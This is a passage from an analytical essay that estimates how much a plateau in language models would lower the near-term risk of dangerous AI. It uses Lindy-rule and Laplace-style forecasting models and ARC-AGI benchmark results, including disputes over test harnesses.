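van Rooij and colleagues move between the two claims in a different way. They say that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely "within the next few decades or so", and later that there is "just no way" to automate the creation of minds. Their theorem describes how the difficulty grows with the complexity of the situations, and no date follows from it. If the proof were sound, there would be no obvious reason to stop at a few decades. Without it, they need some other evidence even for those decades. Their advice to cognitive scientists, not to mistake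 an AI system for an explanation of the mind, is sensible either way. But their theorem can't justify a policy on AI risk.

A short-term forecast can also become permanent if it is repeated every year. Suppose AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives within the next seven years is then always about 7%, so an official could truthfully say "probably not within seven years" every January for 50 years. The chance that AGI arrives at some point in those 50 years is about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Each forecast would have been reasonable, but it would be unreasonable to use them one after another to put off all preparation.

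A deadline or a warning sign would prevent this. Carlini asks people who think language models have a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to agree that they were wrong if a model crosses it. Policymakers who put off work on AGI could do the same, but the limit they name would have to cover successors to language models too, in case one of those is the first AGI. Brookings says most of the effort should go elsewhere "for the time being", but doesn't say what would end that period.

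## How much a plateau lowers the risk, worked in numbers

"Not soon" can describe a 2% risk or a 40% one, so the illustrative model below puts numbers on step 3. Its inputs are guesses, and its purpose is to show which guesses matter.

### The model

Choose a period of *T* years. Let *a* be the chance that somebody builds dangerous AI within that period if language models don't plateau. If they do plateau, somebody has to find a successor and then scale it up. Write *F*(*t*) for the chance that someone finds a successor within *t* years, and *L* for the scale-up lag in years. A successor found after year *T* − *L* comes too late to be dangerous within the period, so

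P(dangerous AI within *T* years | plateau) = *F*(*T* − *L*).

A plateau therefore multiplies the chance of dangerous AI by *F*(*T* − *L*)/*a*. If *a* is 50% and *F*(*T* − *L*) is 10%, the plateau cuts that chance by 80%.

Getting from dangerous AI to catastrophe takes one more step. Let *c*ₗ be the chance that dangerous AI causes a catastrophe if it is a language model, and *c*ₛ the chance if it is a successor. Then

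(risk with a plateau)/(risk without one) = [*F*(*T* − *L*)/*a*] × [*c*ₛ/*c*ₗ].

The second fraction cancels only if dangerous AI is equally likely to cause a catastrophe on both routes. Suppose *a* is 50%, *F*(*T* − *L*) is 33% and *c*ₗ is 10%, which makes the risk of catastrophe 5% without a plateau. If a dangerous successor were twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as a dangerous LLM, a plateau would raise the risk to 6.7%. If it were half as likely to, as Marcus and Goertzel might hope, a plateau would lower the risk to 1.7%. The extra years could also lower *c*ₛ if people used them to prepare. Nobody can measure *c*ₗ or *c*ₛ yet, so the figures below are for dangerous AI only. They give the change in catastrophe risk only if *c*ₗ and *c*ₛ are equal.

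### Where Alexander's 25% comes from

Alexander's estimate of a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years rests on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. In this case the thing that lasts is the wait for the next big discovery. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how the rule can follow from simple assumptions. Applied to a successor, his derivation goes like this:

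1. Suppose the chance of a discovery is a constant rate *k* per year. If we knew *k*, the chance of still having no successor after *t* years would be *e*^(−*kt*).
2. We don't know *k*, so treat every value between 0 and some maximum *K* as equally likely, and average *e*^(−*kt*) over all of them. The average is (1 − *e*^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), which is very close to 1/(*Kt*) once *Kt* is large.
3. We do know that *A* years have passed since the last breakthrough without another. The chance of *t* more years without one is the average at *A* + *t* divided by the average at *A*, which is *A*/(*A* + *t*).
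4. The chance of a discovery within *t* years is whatever remains:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − *A*/(*A* + *t*) = *t*/(*t* + *A*).

*K* drops out, so the age of the last breakthrough, *A*, is the only input. *F* reaches 25% when *t* = *A*/3 and 50% when *t* = *A*. Alexander's arithmetic is correct. He dates the transformer to 2017, so *A* is 9 and the 25% point comes after three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so *A* is 16 and the 25% point comes after five years and four months, which he rounds to five years.

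In step 1 the true rate never changes, but the estimated rate falls because, as Ord explains, each year without a discovery is evidence that *k* is low. With *A* = 9 the estimate is 1/9, or about 11% a year. After ten more years without a discovery it would be 1/19, or about 5% a year.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) reaches the same formula by fixing a fault in the rule of succession, which is that its answer depends on the unit of time. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the rule gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade when we count in decades, but 11/21 when we count in years. As the units get smaller, the answer approaches 1/2, which is also what *A*/(*A* + *t*) gives. For a self-improving machine in the next decade, the chance rises from the rule's earlier 12.5% to 10/(10 + 60), or about 14%.

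The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived this rule by assuming that he was not observing at a special moment. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Caves (2000) tells this story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* to argue against the rule.

### Ten years, then five

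The table uses *T* = 10, which runs to late 2036, and *a* = 50%. It compares Alexander's two versions of the rule with a constant discovery rate of 2% a year. The falls are relative to *a*.

| Discovery of a successor | Chance of dangerous AI, *L* = 2 | Fall | Chance of dangerous AI, *L* = 5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy rule, *A* = 9 | 47% | 6% | 36% | 29% |
| Lindy rule, *A* = 16 | 33% | 33% | 24% | 52% |
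| Constant 2% a year | 15% | 70% | 10% | 81% |

Someone who accepts the top row and a two-year lag should conclude that a plateau in language models barely lowers the risk. This is roughly Alexander's position. He grants that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but argues at Astral Codex Ten that most of that time was spent scaling up, which the laboratories have now done. Someone who accepts the bottom row can fairly say that the same plateau makes dangerous AI much less likely.

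The reduction also depends on *a*, and is smaller for people who expected little from language models in the first place. A figure of 50% suits someone already alarmed about language models. The answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied at most about 20% for AGI over roughly the same ten years. If *a* is 20%, a 2% discovery rate and a two-year lag cut it by only about a quarter, to 15%.

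With *a* = 20%, the Lindy rule's 47% would mean that a plateau more than doubled the danger. This makes sense only if the plateau speeds up the search for a successor, since people could also find one while language models were still improving. A reader who puts *a* at 20% and doesn't expect such a boost should conclude that 47% is too high.

With *T* = 5, if *a* is 50% over ten years and the danger arrives at a steady rate, *a* is about 29% over five. A two-year lag leaves three years for the discovery, and the chance of making it in that time is 25% with *A* = 9, 16% with *A* = 16 and 6% at 2% a year. A five-year lag leaves no time for the discovery, so *F*(0) is zero and a plateau removes all the risk by this route, whatever the discovery rate.

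That zero depends on the assumed lag, though. If the lag is equally likely to be two years or five, the chance with *A* = 9 rises to 12.5%. The scale-up may also have begun already. If the crucial idea appeared in a neglected 2024 paper, two of the five years have passed. And the lag might be close to zero for the small team that Byrnes worries about.

### More than one discovery, and doubts about the plateau

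So far one discovery has been enough. Suppose instead that AGI needs two, that each has a 5% chance per year, and that nobody can look for the second until somebody has made the first. With a two-year lag there are eight years to find them. The chance of making at least one discovery in eight years is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. The chance of making both is

1 − 0.95⁸ − 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 6%.

If AGI needed three discoveries, the chance would be 0.6%. (If researchers could search for two at the same time, the chance of finding both would be 0.34², or about 11%.) This is the strongest defense of step 3, and Newport's "many, many key technical innovations" would be a good reason for confidence if each were this hard.

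But smaller discoveries come more often. Suppose AGI needs twelve modest ones and the field makes two a year on average, at random intervals. The chance of getting all twelve within eight years is then about 87%. A sceptic therefore has to defend both how many discoveries AGI needs and how often the field makes them.

The sceptic may also be wrong about the plateau. If *q* is the probability of a plateau, the overall chance of dangerous AI is

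*q* × *F*(*T* − *L*) + (1 − *q*) × *a*.

Suppose someone is 70% sure of a plateau and puts the ten-year chance of AGI at 50% without one. If there is a plateau, they expect a 2% annual discovery rate and a two-year lag, which lower the chance to about 15%. Their overall chance is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 25%, of which 15 points come from the possibility that language models become AGI. Even a proof that no successor could exist would therefore leave their overall chance at 15%.

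### What is wrong with the Lindy rule

The answer depends heavily on which breakthrough starts the clock. Alexander's list of discoveries offers several:

| Last breakthrough of the size needed | *A* in 2026 | Successor within 8 years | Successor within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 80% | 71% |
| Training on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 67% | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 47% | 36% |
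| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 33% | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 12% | 8% |

The right row depends on how big a discovery AGI requires, which is what the two sides disagree about. All the rows may also be wrong, since none of these discoveries led to AGI and perhaps none was the size needed. In that case we would count from 1956, when the field began, which makes *A* 70 and lowers the chances to 10% and 7%.

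A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that this is a statistical argument from one data point. Another defended it with the example of a video game in which monsters drop a rare item at an unknown rate. The longer you fight without getting the item, the longer you should expect to keep fighting. A third accepted this for cases of complete ignorance, but said we also know the gaps between past AI discoveries, and that they have been shrinking.

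We can try using those gaps. When there have been *S* events in the *B* years since the first of them, Sevilla and Erdil recommend (1 + *t*/*B*)^(−*S*) as the chance of no more in the next *t* years. If we count the discoveries of 1967, 2010 and 2017, then *S* is 3, *B* is 59, and the chance of another within eight years is 32%. If we leave out the 1967 discovery, the perceptron, then *S* is 2, *B* is 16, and the chance is 56%. More data points don't solve the problem, because we still have to decide which discoveries to count.

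The rule also fails when we know something useful about the case. Caves imagines meeting a woman at her 50th birthday party. The formula gives her a one in three chance of living past 150. We learn from her age only that she has lived to 50, and we should base any further expectations on what we already know about human lifespans. Alexander accepts a similar limit in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he recommends the rule for "conditions of true ignorance".

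We aren't completely ignorant about AI research. As noted earlier, growth in the field could raise the discovery rate, and a shortage of easy ideas could lower it. Ord shows that a version of the rule survives if the rate changes over time as *kt*^β, where *k* is again unknown and β is greater than −1. For a successor this gives

*F*(*t*) = 1 − [*A*/(*A* + *t*)]^(β + 1).

With β = 0 this is the formula above, which gives a 47% chance of a successor within eight years when *A* is 9. That chance rises to 72% if the rate grows in proportion to time (β = 1) and falls to 27% if the rate shrinks with the square root of time (β = −½). Alexander expects the rate to grow on balance, partly because AI systems will do some of the research. He therefore calls his estimate of the wait "a useful upper bound", which it is only if he is right that the rate will grow.

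### Starting from a lower guess

The most thorough alternative is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report written before ChatGPT for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson asked what someone should think about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort the field was making and that it hadn't yet succeeded. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

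He began with Laplace's rule, counting each year since 1956 as a trial. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Those early odds were unreasonably high, and the 20% estimate is still somewhat too high for the same reason.

Davidson fixes this by choosing the first-year chance separately. In his preferred version, if that chance is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. He chose *N* by looking at comparable efforts, including 11 ambitious scientific and technological projects that took a median of 75 years. He settled on 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value, though he calls all his arguments for these values "fairly weak". With *N* at 300, the chance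 of AGI by 2036 was 4%.

Davidson also tried defining trials by effort instead of years. If each trial is a percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computation used to train the largest systems, then rapid growth means more trials in the coming years. Counting researchers' work raises the 4% to 8%, and counting computation raises it to 15%. He combined all three versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and ended with 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

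His end date matches that of the ten-year period used here, and his figure is for AGI itself, so there is no need to subtract a lag for building it. Compared with an *a* of 50%, 8% is 84% lower and 18% is 64% lower. Nearly six of the sixteen years in his forecast have passed without AGI, which would lower his figures a little further.

Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, which he lists as a weakness of his method. A sceptic could see this as an advantage, because if progress in language models is not progress towards AGI, we should ignore it when estimating how far away AGI is, and use something like Davidson's prior instead. This is better numerical support for step 3 than anything Brookings or El Louadi offer. The support is weaker the more a successor would be built from parts of language models, since progress on those parts would also be progress towards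 AGI.

The same correction applies to Alexander's rule. A shorter post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, describes the correction as adding *M* imaginary years of failure to the real ones, so that *F*(*t*) = *t*/(*t* + *A* + *M*). If a sensible person in 2017 would have given a 1 in 20 chance of another breakthrough as big as the transformer within a year, then *M* is 19, and the chance of a successor within eight years falls from 47% to 22%.

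In Davidson's framework, decades of failure to build AGI don't push the chance of it arriving by 2036 much below 5%, which is less helpful to sceptics. A much lower estimate requires having believed, before research started, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower probabilities of success in the early years, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because they include the possibility that only one step remains. The drop from 34% to 6% therefore applies only if we have reason to think both discoveries are still to come.

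### When "sharply lower" is true

Under one reasonable definition, a plateau lowers the risk "sharply" if it cuts the ten-year chance by at least three quarters, from 50% to 12.5% or less. A weaker definition requires it only to halve the chance. The next table gives the highest constant annual discovery rate that satisfies each definition.

| Confidence in a plateau | Cut by three quarters, *L* = 2 | Cut by three quarters, *L* = 5 | Halved, *L* = 2 | Halved, *L* = 5 |
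|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 70% | Impossible | Impossible | 1.9% | 3.0% |

Cutting the risk by three quarters therefore requires both near-certainty about the plateau and a low discovery rate for a successor. Davidson's estimates of the first-year chance of AGI range from 0.1% to 1%. Someone who is 90% sure of a plateau and thinks the discovery rate is that low can reasonably say that the danger is sharply lower.

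Alexander's rule makes this much harder. Even if the plateau were certain, the last breakthrough of the required size would have to be at least 56 years old if the lag is two years, or 35 if it is five. Modern deep learning is 16 years old, so the lag would have to be almost eight years. If a discovery on the scale of the transformer would be enough, scaling it up would have to take nearly nine of the ten years.

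## Whether language models are being replaced piece by piece

All of these calculations assume that someone discovers a successor and then scales it up. The dead-end argument similarly assumes that language models stop improving, researchers look for another method, and the new method starts from scratch. Since 2024, though, developers have kept the language model and changed how they train it, what software surrounds it and how long it runs. If a successor arrives through changes like these, there may be no noticeable stop in progress and hardly any reprieve from the risk.

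### What developers have added

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A common version goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight.
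2. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a score of 1 or 0.
3. The training routine subtracts the average score. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The routine adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in each solution more or less probable, in proportion to that number.

Unlike text prediction, which rewards a model for matching what a person wrote, this training rewards whatever worked, including steps no person would have written. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

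DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero scored 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with about 40% for the model DeepSeek started from. R1, which did learn from human examples, scored 76%.

Developers also gave models tools. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. For example, a model that can run code can write a program to do a long multiplication instead of having to get every digit right itself.

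Memory is a third addition. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job soon exceeds the limit. Without changing the model's parameters, the surrounding software can delete the oldest material, have the model summarise it (which developers call compaction), or let the model keep notes.

An agent combines these parts in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software (which developers call a harness) performs it, and the model reads the result and chooses again, sometimes for hours. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

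### A test for unfamiliar puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a test well suited to judging whether these additions matter. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task. As *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains, a solver should need only basic ideas about things like objects, shapes and symmetry, so a large store of facts shouldn't help much.

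Chollet was a sceptic too. In 2024 he called language models a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set back progress towards it by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He thought a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text, fetches the one that fits the prompt and applies it. In his view, this could make the model very skilled, but it couldn't combine old programs into a new one for a task unlike any it had encountered.

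The early scores fitted Chollet's theory. Over four years of building larger models, OpenAI raised the best score of its GPT series on ARC-AGI-1 from 0% to 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm" and that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced these results.

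| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3, 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o1 at its highest setting | 35% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software, December 2025 | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% |
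| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

(The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the test's standard harness. The figure for March is from the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.)

Three facts limit what the o3 result shows. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks. In its expensive mode, it cost about $4,560 per task, while a person would do one for about $5. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 also don't require a generally capable system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a specialised network with only 75 million parameters, which its developers trained from scratch in a few hours on one chip. They used the public tasks, so its score isn't directly comparable with o3's. Unlike o3, though, a small network built for these puzzles can't do much else.

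ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, came out in March 2025. That June, ARC Prize reported "common and complete failure" among the leading reasoning models. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6%. By then, the company Poetiq had also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by adding software that made the model repeatedly check and revise its answers.

ARC Prize (2025) suspected that some of this improvement came from familiarity with the test. In one of its checks, a Gemini model used the test's usual numbering of colours although nobody had told it that the numbers stood for colours. The model had probably trained on a lot of similar tasks, but this doesn't mean it had memorised the private ones.

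### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 was a much bigger change. It puts the system in a simple game without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach it. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with a human baseline, so Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of games it finished. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public ones.

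ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when ARC Prize used a harness that keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long games.

The argument about this had begun in July, when OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much. According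 to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out companies' own settings to make comparisons fair.

Both sides have a point, but about different questions. For comparing Astra with Sol, the right scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which greatly exaggerated the improvement. For judging danger, the 99.9% matters more, because anyone who deploys a model can give it a memory.

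The higher figure also shows how much the additions can contribute. Astra scored 96.7% in the harness with better memory even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Keeping track of a game seems to have mattered more than thinking longer before each move. Strands Agents, a vendor of harness software, claims that its own product raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

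ARC Prize is "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". The games are small worlds with fixed rules, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. But ARC Prize had expected people to remain better at learning from few actions, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

### What counts as a language model

Experts disagreed even about how o3 works, as Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports. Chollet guessed that it searches through many possible chains of reasoning, with a second model judging which look promising. OpenAI's Nat McAleese described o1 as "just an LLM trained with RL" and said o3 took the same training further. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought both might be a single language model writing one token after another. By LeCun's definition, discussed earlier,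 Chollet's version of o3 would no longer be a pure LLM, while McAleese's presumably still would be. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists "Base LLMs" and "Reasoning Systems" as separate categories.

How we should read the last two years depends on whether we define "language model" narrowly or broadly. If the term covers only text predictors, sceptics were largely right about ARC-AGI-1, where years of scaling had achieved very little. But something better soon followed, with o3 appearing in the same year as GPT-4o. Developers built reasoning models such as o3 on top of language models instead of starting again, and Astral Codex Ten predicts that they will build a successor the same way.

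Under the broad definition, Astra is also a language model, and language models have kept improving on these tests. A sceptic can still say that they lack something essential, but has to name something developers haven't already added.

The quick arrival of reasoning models is only one precedent, so it doesn't prove that a successor will come just as quickly. o3 wasn't AGI, and the remaining discoveries may be much harder than this one.

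### The case that the limits remain

LeCun thinks these additions are workarounds. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he calls chains of reasoning "a very, very inefficient way" of making a text predictor approximate reasoning. In his view, language models still have no world model to search and are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions.

He has some evidence of inefficiency. On one ARC task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the version Google designed to think longer used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle. But an inefficient method can still work, and developers can make it more efficient.

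The claim "completely incapable" is harder to defend. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these programs are a world model and a search that uses it, although Astra wrote the model as code instead of learning it from video.

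LeCun makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where he thinks most of the reasoning is handling symbols. The grid games in ARC-AGI-3 are close to both. His objection therefore still applies to robots and chemical plants, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test and whose rules nobody can write down as neatly.

The other surviving objection is that these systems can't learn continually. Astra's parameters stay fixed during a game, so it has learned the rules only in the sense that they are in its notes. Like Byrnes's chess engines, such systems could keep improving at what they do well without ever gaining this ability.

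How serious this is depends on what notes can hold. They can store facts. Code can also store some skills, as Astra's route-finding program did, and a later run could reuse that program. But people have many skills they can't write down, such as sensing that a customer is about to lose patience. If learning such skills requires changing the network itself, better notes won't be enough.

ARC Prize identified a related limit in December 2025, saying that reasoning models could reliably automate a task if they already contained enough knowledge of the subject and if something could check their answers. Both conditions are unsurprising given the training method described above, in which the model has to succeed occasionally and a program has to detect when it does. Somebody has to supply the knowledge and build the checker for each new field, which is slow and expensive, whereas people can learn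 a new job without anyone doing this for them.

### The case that the parts are arriving

In December 2024, Chollet said that o3 differed in two ways from the kind of system he considered the best path to AGI. Its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, so it couldn't run them to see whether they worked. It also relied on reasoning that human experts had labelled, whereas AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had learned board games by playing against itself.

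Developers have since made progress on both without having to abandon language models. A month later, R1-Zero scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1 without human examples of reasoning, close to the 15.8% scored by R1, which had them. Both scores are far below o3's, and ARC Prize thought human examples were still necessary for reasoning across many subjects. Astra can now write, run and correct real programs.

Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and he claims these developments as a victory. In April 2026 he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is "NOT a pure LLM". Its leaked source code showed a central file of 3,167 lines, full of ordinary if-then rules. "The paradigm has changed," he concluded. In May, Marcus (2026) called the labs' use of such tools "absolute vindication"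 and said he had made the same argument in an earlier piece about o3 and Grok 4.

Claude Code is weaker evidence for this than he suggests. Nearly all software contains if-then rules, and having many of them doesn't show that they produce the system's intelligence. One of his readers pointed out that OpenAI had put simple text-matching rules around GPT-3. If those rules make a system a hybrid, hybrids are several years older than Claude Code and the paradigm didn't change in 2026.

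A fairer test changes one part and keeps the rest. With the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra, a better network, raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Switching Astra to a different harness raised the score by another 37 points, but that harness added memory rather than logical rules.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* offers better support for Marcus. Case and Danger built a system with no neural network, which scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The neural system alone had scored 24.03% on the private tasks. Those last two figures may come from different sets of tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

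In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for the games, a bit like algebra, to record where things were and plan its moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". But the network produced the notation itself, which may equally please people who expected networks to learn to use symbols without anyone building them in. Richard Sutton still thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American.

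### What Marcus's victory would do to the reprieve

If Marcus is right, the dead-end argument is a weak reason to expect lower near-term risk. He says language models needed a different design and that the leading companies have begun to adopt it. They did so without a collapse in funding or a long search.

He does say that hybrids are only the first of four steps, and that the other three will come "in time". Some invented numbers show why it matters how they come. Suppose each of the three has a 20% chance per year of arriving, as a constant rate. If researchers must find them in order and then spend two years scaling up the result, they have eight years for the discoveries within a ten-year period. The expected number of discoveries in that time is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the chance of getting all three is

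1 − *e*^(−1.6) × (1 + 1.6 + 1.6²/2) ≈ 22%.

If researchers can instead look for all three at once, and add each to a system that already runs at full scale, they have the whole ten years. The chance is then

(1 − *e*^(−2))³ ≈ 65%.

The chance nearly triples, even though the discoveries are equally hard in both calculations. The second calculation assumes that every missing part can be added to existing systems, which LeCun denies. If JEPA has to replace the language model completely, the first calculation is closer to the truth.

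ARC Prize considers reasoning models "on par with the invention of LLMs". If so, the Lindy rule should be applied from 2024 instead of 2017, and it would predict another breakthrough of that size much sooner.

Marcus remains cautious. He called the robustness of Astra's world models "THE key question" and proposed trying Astra on the ten tasks from his late 2024 bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

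### What would separate the two readings

Scores on the day a new test comes out would be more informative than more high scores on existing tests, which both readings predict. Leading models did badly on ARC-AGI-2 when it was new and scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, which supports the view that they lacked something general. But models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, whereas Astra reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months. Either the models are becoming more general or companies have become quicker at preparing for this kind of test.

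ARC Prize is considering how its next tests might measure open-ended innovation and self-improvement. If existing models do well before anyone has trained them on similar tasks or adapted their harnesses, it will be hard to argue that each success needs its own repair. If they score near zero again and improve only after months of engineering, LeCun's reading will look more plausible.

The same comparison would work for jobs. Researchers could record how many examples, checkers and changes to the harness people must supply before an agent becomes competent in each new field. If the tenth field takes as much human work as the first, the system still can't learn a job on its own. If the work falls to almost nothing, the system has gained that ability, whether or not people still call it a language model.

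## Whether researchers and existing models would find a successor quickly

If developers can't add the missing abilities to language models, someone has to find another method that produces them. The calculations above used a guess for the rate of discovery. That rate depends on how many people are searching, where they search, and, increasingly, how much today's models can help them.

### More researchers, harder ideas

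Alexander assumes that a growing workforce roughly makes up for the easy ideas running out. Economists have measured both effects in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. In their best-known example, each doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). For the economy as a whole, it halves every 13 years, a figure that *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) also discusses.

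The pace of progress held up anyway because the workforce grew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. This supports Alexander's assumption, as long as the workforce keeps growing. Hiring could instead stop when language models plateau. If a discovery rate of 5% a year then shrank by 6.8% annually, as productivity did in chips, the chance of finding a successor within eight years would be about 28% instead of 34%, so harder ideas make only a modest difference over a decade at that rate.

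A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions measuring researchers' productivity by percentage growth in chip density. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 32 million times as dense as they were, so the latest doubling added vastly more density than the first. If we count density added instead, researchers have become far more productive. Neither measure fits the search for a successor to large language models very well, since the field may need only one discovery or a handful.

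AI companies have expanded much faster than chip makers did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, an eighteenfold increase takes about 2.6 to 4.2 years. The paper also uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computation as it did a year earlier.

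They measure the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and the computation for experiments. Both roughly triple each year, so the return is

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Steady progress has required very rapid growth in effort. If effort stopped growing and each year added only a fixed amount of efficiency, efficiency would rise about tenfold in eight years, compared with more than 6,500-fold if it kept tripling every year. But these figures mostly describe how quickly people refine existing methods, and nobody has a comparable series for the discovery of new paradigms.

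More researchers also means more duplicated work. Economists often represent this by making the rate of discovery proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers. Doubling the rate takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, and four times as many if λ is ½.

### Do language models crowd out the alternatives?

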